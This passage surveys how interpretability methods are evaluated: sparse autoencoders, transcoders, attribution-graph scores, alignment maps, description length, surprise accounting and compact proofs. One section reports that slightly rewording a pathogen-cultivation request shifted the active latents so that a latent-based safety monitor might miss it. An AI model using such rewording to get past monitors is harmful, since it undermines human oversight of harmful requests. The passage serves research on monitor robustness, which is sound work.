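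Two parts of this test don't come from the explanations. Quantile normalization takes the frequency and strength of each latent's activity from the transcoder, and the skip connection presumably still processed the real input, since the researchers describe replacing only the encoder. Even with this help, the explanations contributed almost nothing in the main experiment.

That result doesn't show that the latents are meaningless, since a single sentence may be too short to distinguish a latent from similar ones. On the Gemma SAE, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama instead of Llama 8B to read the explanations raised the share of active latents identified only from 42% to 44%. Telling the 8B model how well each explanation had scored raised it to 58%.

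NLAs rebuild activations from text much better, but the model that reads their explanations is trained together with the model that writes them, whereas Llama was not trained on these explanations.

Explanations can fail like this and still have high interpretability scores. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Every explanation had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The neurons were active on only 64% of the texts that fit their explanations, and the explanations fit only 50% of the texts on which the neurons were active.

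The original score used ten passages for each neuron, five on which it was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active on "2000" but not "2001", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. For instance, they gave it prompts like "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's value with the value it takes for another year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should change to match. They found little or no evidence of such effects.

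### Networks that have learned nothing

A description can be accurate without revealing anything about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The SAEs for the random and trained models often had similar interpretability scores and reconstruction errors. The difference was larger for small models.

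In this experiment, the SAE was trained normally but the language model had learned nothing, whereas in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, parts of the dictionary were random.

The interpretability scores did depend on information about the tokens, because they fell close to chance in a control that replaced each token's vector with new random numbers every time the token appeared. Normally, a random network receives the same vector for a token each time and preserves some of that information. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "carrot". The explanation "active on the word carrot" is then correct, but it describes the text rather than a computation that the model learned.

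Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how many different tokens each latent responded to. This number tended to rise in later layers of the trained models, which suggests more abstract latents, while latents in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers recommend comparisons with random networks because a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computation, but they don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

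With a sufficiently flexible method, one can even find a specific algorithm in a random network. To test whether a model uses a certain algorithm, researchers often train an alignment map $\phi$. This is a reversible function that turns an activation $h$ into new coordinates $(u, v)$, where $u$ is meant to hold an intermediate value of the algorithm. They take $u^*$ from a different input with activation $h^*$, and convert the result back into an activation:

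$$\phi(h) = (u, v), \qquad \phi(h^*) = (u^*, v^*), \qquad h' = \phi^{-1}(u^*, v).$$

The model then continues from $h'$. The test succeeds if the model's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same exchange.

Most researchers require $\phi$ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, this test can match any network that solves a task with any algorithm for it. The proof assumes that:

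- there are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer;
- the steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.

Under these conditions, the map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from its activation and look up the algorithm's intermediate value. After the exchange, it can choose an activation that produces the required answer. In that case, the map does the computing, and the network only has to give different inputs different activations and turn the chosen activation into an answer.

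The researchers then trained such maps on Pythia models, using a task in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's only intermediate value records the order of the names. With a flexible map, models with random weights gave the answer that the algorithm predicted in 100% of the tests, although they couldn't do the task. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps.

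Testing the maps on names that weren't in their training data would have exposed the problem in this case, because the maps failed on sentences containing such names. Linear maps followed the model's own progress on the task more closely, which makes them more believable. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify this intuition, and that linear maps sometimes also did better than the model itself.

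A flexible map is also opaque, and it inflates the score just as an error term or a frozen attention pattern does, although it comes from the researcher rather than the model. Before using such a map, a researcher could train one on an untrained copy of the model. If it scores as high as a map trained on the trained model, the score is no evidence that the trained model uses the algorithm.

### Changing the input

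Unlike a stored error vector, SAEs and transcoders work on any prompt, but rewording a sentence may change their description of it even when the meaning stays the same. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. After the wording was changed slightly, the most active latents were about workplace culture, so someone monitoring them might have let the request through.

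They measured this by comparing the 20 most active latents before and after a paraphrase. The overlap is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share ten latents, for example, have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The averages across layers for three of the models were:

| Model and substitute | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
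| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Not all of these changes count against the substitutes. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time, so the latents may often have reflected a real change in the model. The synonyms also came from a lexical database and may not always have preserved the meaning. A fairer test would use only paraphrases that leave the model's prediction unchanged, although the model could still reach the same prediction in a different way.

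A high overlap wouldn't prove much on its own. As Ladner and Althoff point out, a substitute in which the same latents are active on every input would have a perfect overlap and give no information about the model. They therefore also checked how far the substitute can depart from the original. For a transcoder, they considered a region $\mathcal{H}$ of activations around those for a sentence and its paraphrases, and looked for the smallest $\delta$ such that

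$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{H}.$$

The left side is the largest error in any single coordinate. (For an SAE, $x$ replaces the MLP's output.) Verification software can prove an upper bound on the smallest valid $\delta$, and a search for bad cases gives a lower bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the growth in error is real and not just a result of conservative proofs.

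Ladner and Althoff then retrained an SAE for GPT-2's sixth layer to keep the proven limit low. This cut the limit by about 90% and the average number of active latents by 81%, to 13.9. Yet the software could still guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 latents that they would stay on the list under paraphrasing. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording, which is plausible given how often its predictions changed.

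The guarantee on $\delta$ covers untested inputs, which ordinary fidelity measures can't do. But $\delta$ still measures fidelity, so an exact copy of the MLP would have a $\delta$ of zero.

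## How much of the computation is left unexplained in practice?

Estimates of how much of a language model's computation researchers can explain range from about 90% to less than 10%, depending largely on the measure used. The table gives a recent figure for each measure. The last row comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits the weights of a small language model into simple parts.

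| Measure | Result | What the researchers tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the substitute misses (FVU) | 27% | CLT for Qwen3-8B | *Cross-Layer TopK*, November 2026 |
| Influence that reaches the output on paths without error nodes (replacement score) | 62% | The same CLT | *Cross-Layer TopK*, November 2026 |
| Input to each node that doesn't come from error nodes (completeness score) | 90% | The same CLT | *Cross-Layer TopK*, November 2026 |
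| Same top prediction when nobody adds the errors back | 50% | CLT for an 18-layer model | Ameisen and colleagues, March 2025 |
| Share of the training compute that gives the same loss | 8–27% | Attention and MLP weights of a four-layer model | Bushnaq and colleagues, April 2026 |

The Qwen CLT appears three times, and someone could honestly describe it as leaving 10%, 27% or 38% unexplained.

### Two scores for the same graph

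The replacement and completeness scores treat an attribution graph as a network through which influence flows from the prompt to the output. *Cross-Layer TopK* gives the full definitions. If $A_{v,u}$ is the direct effect of node $u$ on node $v$, the calculation starts by taking absolute values and dividing by the total input to $v$:

$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'}|A_{v,u'}|}.$$

The inputs to every node now add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the numbers along it, and the matrix

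$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

adds up all paths between two nodes, whatever their length. If $t$ is the output, $B_{t,u}$ is the total influence of node $u$ on it.

A path traced back from the output can end only at a token of the prompt or at an error node, because nothing else lacks inputs. The influences of the tokens and the error nodes therefore add up to 1, and the replacement score is the tokens' share:

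$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{t,e}.$$

The completeness score considers one step at a time. Let $f_v$ be the fraction of node $v$'s input that comes from tokens and latents. The score is the average of $f_v$ over all nodes that have inputs, weighted by their influence on the output:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v}, \qquad w_v = B_{t,v},\quad w_t = 1.$$

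For example, suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from latent A and 0.2 from an error node. Latent A gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. The only path from the token to the output has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, so the replacement score is 0.4. In the completeness score, the output has $f = 0.8$ and a weight of 1, and A has $f = 0.5$ and a weight of 0.8, so the score is (0.8 + 0.4)/1.8, or about 0.67.

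The gap between the scores grows with depth. If 5% of the influence enters through error nodes at each of ten steps, the completeness score is 0.95, but only $0.95^{10}$ of the influence, or about 60%, travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. With 20 steps, that share falls to about 36%.

In fact, each score determines the other once the length of the paths is known:

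$$1 - \text{replacement} = \Big(\sum_v w_v\Big)\,(1 - \text{completeness}).$$

The sum of the weights equals the average number of steps from the output back to the end of a path. In the small example, this sum is 1.8, and 1.8 × 0.33 gives the missing 0.6. The completeness score can therefore be high even when the replacement score is poor, if the paths are long. Completeness may be more useful for finding what directly caused a particular latent to activate, but explaining how the prompt led to the answer requires unbroken paths.

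### Scores of real graphs

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one example prompt. The graph from a 10-million-latent CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. The graph from per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.37 and 0.78. Both explained the input to a typical node about equally well, so nearly all of the CLT's advantage came from shorter paths. By the formula above, its paths averaged about two steps, compared with almost three for the per-layer transcoders.

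For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven latents that all represent Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces them with latents in the first layer that write to all later layers. This mostly avoids the risk that a missing latent will break the chain. But if the original model builds up the signal in several steps, the CLT's higher score comes partly from skipping them.

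*Cross-Layer TopK* reports averages over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The best CLT had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. The replacement score is almost the same as the one Anthropic reported 20 months earlier, but the methods may still have improved in that time, since Anthropic's score comes from a single graph for a model with half as many layers.

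The method's main change is to choose the 360 strongest latents across all layers for each token, instead of the ten strongest in each layer. This lets the CLT use more latents where reconstruction is hard. With ten latents in every layer, FVU averaged 27%, but it was above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last layer. FVU falls slowly as the dictionary grows. Doubling the number of latents reduced it by about 11%, for example from 27% to 24%. At that rate, halving FVU would take about 76 times as many latents, although the researchers tested only a fourfold range.

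A better reconstruction doesn't always give a better replacement score. Of the four CLT designs the paper compares, the one with JumpReLU had the worst FVU (32%) but the second-best replacement score (0.589). It had 452 active latents per token instead of 360, which gave influence more paths around the error nodes. Activating more latents can thus raise the score without making the graph easier to understand, as the perfect score of the unaltered MLPs shows.

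The choice of prompts also affects the result. To exclude trivial predictions, the researchers kept a prompt only if Qwen predicted the next token correctly with less than about 82% confidence, and the token was rare and hadn't appeared earlier in the prompt. But the last condition also excludes every case like "Aunt Sally", where the model repeats an earlier word and the frozen attention patterns hide most of the explanation.

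### What remains after pruning

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges, which is too many to read, so researchers prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They then recompute the scores, counting the removed nodes as errors. Ameisen and colleagues find that they can usually remove about 90% of the nodes while lowering completeness by only 20%.

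They give four versions of the graph for an acronym prompt:

| Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The simplified diagrams in their papers are smaller still. The researchers choose the nodes by hand, group similar latents, and leave out necessary but dull parts, such as latents that indicate a math problem. For that reason, they don't score these diagrams. Most readers see only the diagrams, so they don't know how much of the computation is missing.

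### Running a model without its errors

Both graph scores describe a model that still includes the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues got their 50% match in top predictions from a harder test, which leaves the error terms out.

That figure depends on their choice of prompts, which excluded any where the original model was more than 80% confident. If a model gives one word a probability of 45% and another 40%, a small disturbance can reverse their order. The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes many words that are easy to predict. But a match shows only that the same token came first, and the other probabilities may have changed a lot.

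KL divergence takes all the probabilities into account, and it can disagree with FVU. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested a simple substitute for the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B, which keeps the most active neurons and sets the others to zero. On its own, the substitute had an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Training a single linear map to correct the output brought the substitute's KL divergence below that of transcoders, although its FVU stayed much higher. Adding more terms lowered FVU but not KL divergence.

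They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behavior. If so, an FVU of 27% is a poor measure of how much of the relevant computation is missing. But the comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because they trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct the MLP's output.

### Replacing every layer

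Good results from replacing one layer may not hold when every layer is replaced. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with transcoders for their four-layer model. When they trained each transcoder separately to preserve the model's predictions, replacing one MLP raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. The combined increase is about the sum of the four separate increases, or slightly more, so most of the damage in this shallow model came from the number of replacements rather than from errors amplifying one another.

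Training the four transcoders together, so that each one received the errors of those before it, reduced the increase in loss to as little as 0.32. But when these transcoders received activations from the original model instead, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2, because they had learned to compensate for errors that were no longer there. Their good score as a group was not evidence that each one had approximated its own MLP.

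Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, studied a deeper network. They trained CLTs for versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and captured roughly 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs. They then replaced more and more of the 12 MLPs in one version, starting from the end, and measured how often it classified images correctly:

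| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100 images | ImageNet-100 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 80.4% |
| Last 5 | 62.1% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | 51.1% | 68.9% |

The late layers were easy to replace, and most of the loss came from the early and middle ones. Per-layer transcoders did slightly better than CLTs when they replaced all 12 MLPs, with 53.9% and 70.1%. CLIP has one token that summarizes the whole image and many others for small patches of it. When the researchers used the CLT only on the summary token, they could replace all 12 MLPs without losing any accuracy.

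Accuracy is only a loose measure of how closely the replacement matches the original, though. Replacing the last five MLPs slightly improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the modified model must have classified some images differently from the original.

Errors can build up even more in image generators, which run the same layers several times for each picture. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] without adding error terms. It compared finished images from 512 prompts, because a small error in each block can grow into a substantial change over 16 layers and four rounds of processing.

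Errors don't have to accumulate across layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes sparse adapters that imitate the MLPs of a reasoning model. Using the adapters in only some layers always changed the predictions less than using them in all layers, and the predictions improved steadily as the researchers restored more of the original layers. The later adapters therefore don't seem to rely on correcting earlier ones. Getting this result required a special term in the training loss. Without that term, the hidden activations were still accurate, but mixing adapters with original layers did much more damage. The adapters may also have an easier task than ordinary transcoders, because they are meant to capture how one model differs from another.

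### How much training the errors undo

A rise in loss of 0.2 means little to most people, so Gao and colleagues proposed a more intuitive scale. Researchers measure the model's loss with the substitute in place, find the point in the original training run when the model had the same loss, and report the share of total training compute used by then.

This is the scale behind their 2024 result for GPT-4, where the same SAE scored 10% on training compute and 98.2% on loss recovered.

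The results of Bushnaq and colleagues help explain how both can be true. Their four-layer model has a loss of 2.71, and one version of their substitute has a loss of 2.94. A model that considered all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary equally likely would have a loss of about 10.8. If removing the layers did that much harm, loss recovered would be

$$\frac{10.8 - 2.94}{10.8 - 2.71} \approx 97\%.$$

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training. The loss falls steeply at the start, when a model learns things like which words are common, and much more slowly later. Comparing the substitute with a zeroed layer credits the substitute with everything the model learned in that early period.

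Bushnaq and colleagues don't use transcoders for their main method. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices of rank 1, plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

A second network predicts which of these parts the model needs for each token. About 10,000 parts were in use across the model, and an average token needed 205 of them. The remainder $\Delta$ is opaque, much like an error term, and the researchers train it to be small and unnecessary.

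| What stays in the model | Loss | Training compute matched |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed parts, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed parts | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only the parts with a predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 12% figure is the most relevant for someone who wants to understand a prediction by studying the 205 parts that the method selects. The 27% figure depends partly on parts that the method classifies as unnecessary.

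Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their result compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, because they decomposed a whole model rather than just one layer. But their model has only 67 million parameters, and the scale depends on how long a model was trained. If developers keep training a model long after its loss has nearly leveled off, even a tiny increase in loss will correspond to a large share of the training compute. A model whose training stopped earlier would get a better score for the same increase in loss.

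### What the figures leave out

The graph scores count frozen attention as explained. When one token influences another through an attention head, the path contains no error node, so it raises the replacement score even if nobody knows why the head attended there. The graph for "Aunt Sally" could score well while missing the main step. The top-prediction test doesn't freeze attention, but it uses the original attention heads, so it doesn't test an explanation of them either. Bushnaq and colleagues' compute figures are an exception because their method also decomposes the attention weights.

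The scores also count only the size of each influence, not its sign. Suppose a latent receives +6 from other latents and -5 from an error node. It counts as 6/11, or 55%, explained. But its total input is 1, and without the error node it would be 6. Whether the latent is active may therefore depend entirely on the unexplained error.

Inactive latents don't appear in the graph, although their inactivity can be the most important fact about a prediction. Ameisen and colleagues found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer a question, and that are suppressed by latents for familiar names. If the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, the explanation has to include why the "can't answer" latents were off. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". The graph for a single prompt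 would not have shown it, and the omission would not have lowered the graph's scores.

The largest omission may be the quality of the labels. A path through latents counts as explained even if the latents' labels are vague or wrong, and Ameisen and colleagues say that their labels are usually much too coarse to account for exactly when a latent is active. For addition, they could check their labels by testing every pair of two-digit numbers, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had labeled a latent for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one for any sum that ends in 5.

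Another check used 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No latent was active on all 12, so a label such as "say 'during'" leaves out what distinguishes these latents from one another. The latents also became more specific as the CLT grew. A larger CLT can therefore raise the replacement score while making simple labels less accurate. The attempt to rebuild a Pythia layer from one-sentence descriptions did hardly better than setting the layer's output to zero, which suggests that the loss from imprecise labels can be very large.

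A replacement score of 0.62 measures how much influence researchers could trace through latents if they understood every latent along the way. It is therefore closer to an upper limit on what they understand about these predictions than to an estimate of it.

### A change of priorities

Some leading research teams no longer treat a complete explanation as their main goal. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described his team's change of direction in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now judges its work by whether it helps with tasks that matter for safety and that researchers can test on today's models.

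Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar decision in December 2026. Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would focus on safety work that could be useful within 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Methods that translate activations into text had made more progress, and Anthropic was already using them to build monitors for its deployed models. These methods don't need a high replacement score to be useful, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

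## How can an explanation be charged for what it copies?

Most scores measure the explained and copied parts of an explanation in different units, or leave out the copied parts. A researcher can put both on one scale by counting the bits needed to write down the explanation and adding the bits needed to correct its errors. An error term then adds its own information content, in bits, to the total.

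This is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to work by Rissanen in 1978. For data $D$ and a model $M$ of the data, the total is

$$L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits that describe the model, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number that someone who already has the model needs to recover the data. The best model has the smallest total. In interpretability, the data are the network's activations and the model is the explanation.

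### The price of an error vector

Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 latents, 32 of which are active on a token, and the activation has 768 dimensions. Naming the active latents takes

$$\log_2 \binom{32768}{32} \approx 362 \text{ bits}.$$

Recording how active each of the 32 latents is, at 8 bits per value, adds 256 bits, for a total of about 620. The error vector has 768 numbers, so at 8 bits each it takes 6,144 bits, about ten times as much. L0 counts only the latents, not the error.

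A dictionary that outputs only zeros needs no bits for latents, but its error is the whole activation, so encoding the error takes as many bits as encoding the activation itself. Adding the error back still gives an exact match, but those bits now count toward the length of the explanation.

The choice of 8 bits matters. One more bit of precision adds 768 bits to the error and only 32 to the latents. On the other hand, errors are usually smaller than activations, so they need fewer bits for the same accuracy. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, take this into account by charging

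$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\delta}\right)$$

bits for each independent direction of the error, where $\lambda$ is the error's variance in that direction and $\delta$ is the squared error that the researcher tolerates.

Suppose the activation has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the dictionary misses 20% of it everywhere. With a tolerance of 0.2, the error costs 384 bits. With a tolerance of 0.01, it costs 1,687. At this stricter tolerance, the latents and the error together take about 2,305 bits, while describing the activation directly, with no dictionary at all, takes 2,557. A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance therefore shortens the description by only 10%. (Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the true saving could be quite different.)

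Fel and colleagues chose their error tolerance by experiment. They made the activations of the image model DINOv3 less and less precise and checked when its performance suffered. Image classification still worked about as well after the activations lost 20% of their variance, but depth estimation got worse once the loss exceeded about 10%. How heavily an error should be penalized therefore depends on the task.

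The dictionary itself is counted only once. With 768 numbers for each of 32,768 latents, it takes about 201 million bits. That is 201 bits per token when spread over a million tokens, or 0.2 bits over a billion.

Other fixed parts also add few bits per token when many tokens share them. The skip matrix of a GPT-2 small transcoder takes 4.7 million bits, or fewer than five per token over a million tokens, even if nobody understands it. Bit counts are much better at catching parts that researchers copy afresh for every prompt, such as frozen attention patterns. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and on a prompt of 100 tokens each head's pattern contains 5,050 weights. At 8 bits per weight, the patterns take about 58,000 bits per token, compared with 74,000 for the error vectors of all 12 MLPs and 7,400 for 32 active latents in each layer. Most attention weights are close to zero and would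 compress well, but the replacement score has no penalty for copying them.

### Choosing a sparse autoencoder by its description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to another person. The sender transmits the active latents, and the receiver uses the SAE's decoder to rebuild the activation. The cost per token is at most about

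$$\text{DL} \lesssim \text{L0}\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $B$ is the number of bits per value and $D$ the number of latents in the dictionary. A public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per value. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376.

They acknowledge that this comparison is slightly unfair because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, but the missing 7% could matter a lot. If the variance is spread evenly, sending the error takes 1.9 fewer bits per number than sending the full activation, or 1,473 fewer bits in total. The SAE's latents take 1,405 bits, so someone who had to send the error as well would save only 68 bits by using the SAE.

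Ayonrinde and colleagues set a maximum error, train SAEs that all come close to it, and choose the one with the shortest description. They don't count the error toward the description's length. This is a reasonable way to choose between SAEs, but it doesn't show how much a researcher copies by adding the error back later.

They also calculate the description length for a lookup table with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. They report 13,993 bits, but they multiply two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, well below the 6,144 bits of the raw activation. The real objection to a lookup table is the size of its dictionary, which the formula leaves out. In a table that covers a billion tokens, naming the right entry takes only 30 bits, but every entry contains 768 numbers and serves a single token, so storing the dictionary takes the full 6,144 bits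 per token.

They trained SAEs directly on images of handwritten digits. Very wide SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits from the training set, and narrow ones learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. This result is encouraging, though the images are much simpler than a language model's activations.

Minimizing description length and minimizing L0 can also lead to different decisions about when to split a feature. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time. An SAE can learn one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version always has a lower L0, because only one latent is ever active at a time. But if A and B are independent, recording which latents are active takes 0.954 bits per token with three latents and 0.938 with two. If A and B nearly always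 occur together, so that both are present 9% of the time, the three latents need only 0.598 bits, and splitting shortens the description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a small number of pieces parsimony and a small number of bits conciseness.

Description length penalizes dense latents less than L0 does. A latent that is active on 90% of tokens takes about 8.5 bits to describe each time it is active, nearly all of them for its value, because its presence is easy to predict. One that is active on 0.25% of tokens takes about 18 bits per activation. A frequency penalty does the opposite, penalizing each activation of the dense latent more heavily.

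Fel and colleagues count the bits for everything, including the error and the dictionary. They compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose latents are grouped into blocks, so that one block can represent a concept with several dimensions. Specifying which 8 of 8,192 four-latent blocks are active takes 89 bits, while specifying which 32 of 32,768 separate latents are active takes 362, although both provide 32 values. On DINOv3, their main design gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. The differences between nearby sizes were small, so they trust the general trend more than any exact number.

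In an older image model, a single block covered curves of every orientation, whereas SAE latents divide the orientations into many narrow ranges. Here the block's shorter description also seems easier to understand. But the block is a small, dense space, and someone still has to work out what its coordinates mean.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, uses bits to measure how well an explanation accounts for a particular fact about a network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives the formula

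$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The surprise of the explanation is the number of things in it that had to be a certain way for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the fact it explains still seems to someone who knows it.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random but always outputs TRUE. The inputs have 256 possible combinations, and without an explanation, the TRUE output for each one carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads.

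| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only $\log_2(1/0.75)$, or 0.415 bits. The circuit has two halves that receive the same inputs. Their NOT gates follow a regular pattern, which makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree and raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Together, these patterns mean that the two halves always compute opposite values, so one of them is always TRUE and the last gate always outputs TRUE.

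Copying doesn't help under this system. A table of all 256 outputs leaves nothing unexplained, but the table takes 256 bits, so the total is the same as with no explanation. ARC accepts a lookup table only if no other explanation has a lower total, which could happen when a network has memorized facts.

Ordinary MDL, applied to the 256 outputs, would choose the model "always TRUE", which takes even fewer than 23 bits to describe but doesn't explain why this circuit always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and counts only the bits needed to describe the patterns that make its output constant.

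ARC hopes to find such explanations for neural networks automatically, by adjusting an explanation's free parameters to reduce the total surprise. This could be difficult. In the example, adding the pattern of NOT gates reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so a search for quick improvements might discard the pattern even though the complete explanation depends on it.

### Compact proofs

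The length of a mathematical proof can also serve as a penalty on an explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy and measured the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations it required.

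| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, like the straightforward explanation that traces every operation.

For the cubic proof, Gross and colleagues used the fact that the model's output is a combination of a few separate paths. They showed that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the others. Checking only these inputs takes about four million times fewer operations and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. (The name means that the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.)

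The sub-cubic proof also uses the mechanism found inside the models. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies whatever it attends to. Numbers far below the largest therefore hardly affect the output, so the proof can treat them as a group. This makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the proven accuracy to 70%.

For each part of the model, someone writing such a proof must either calculate what the part does, which makes the proof longer, or assume that it does as much damage as it possibly could, which lowers the proven accuracy. Gross and colleagues compare this assumption to ablation with the worst possible replacement values. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate description of the attention mechanism tended to prove a higher accuracy.

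The main obstacle is unexplained noise. Suppose 100 errors each have size 1 and a random sign. Their sum is typically about 10, but anyone who can't prove that the signs are unrelated has to assume the worst case, which is 100.

In these tiny models, the matrix that determines the attention scores is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. But that matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers simplified each of those separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so even for models this small the proof established nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors in a network don't accumulate. Larger models have many more layers where this problem could occur.

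For this reason, ARC doesn't expect proofs to work for large neural networks. It prefers heuristic explanations, which assume that errors are unrelated unless someone has found a connection. Mathematicians reason similarly when they guess that one tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. ARC made a heuristic explanation for one of the models that Gross and colleagues studied, and the explanation's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds. But a heuristic explanation gives no guarantee, because someone may later find a connection that changes the estimate. According to *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of safety research, the current aim is to predict a network's outputs at least as accurately as running it on a sample of inputs would.

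### The parsimony criterion

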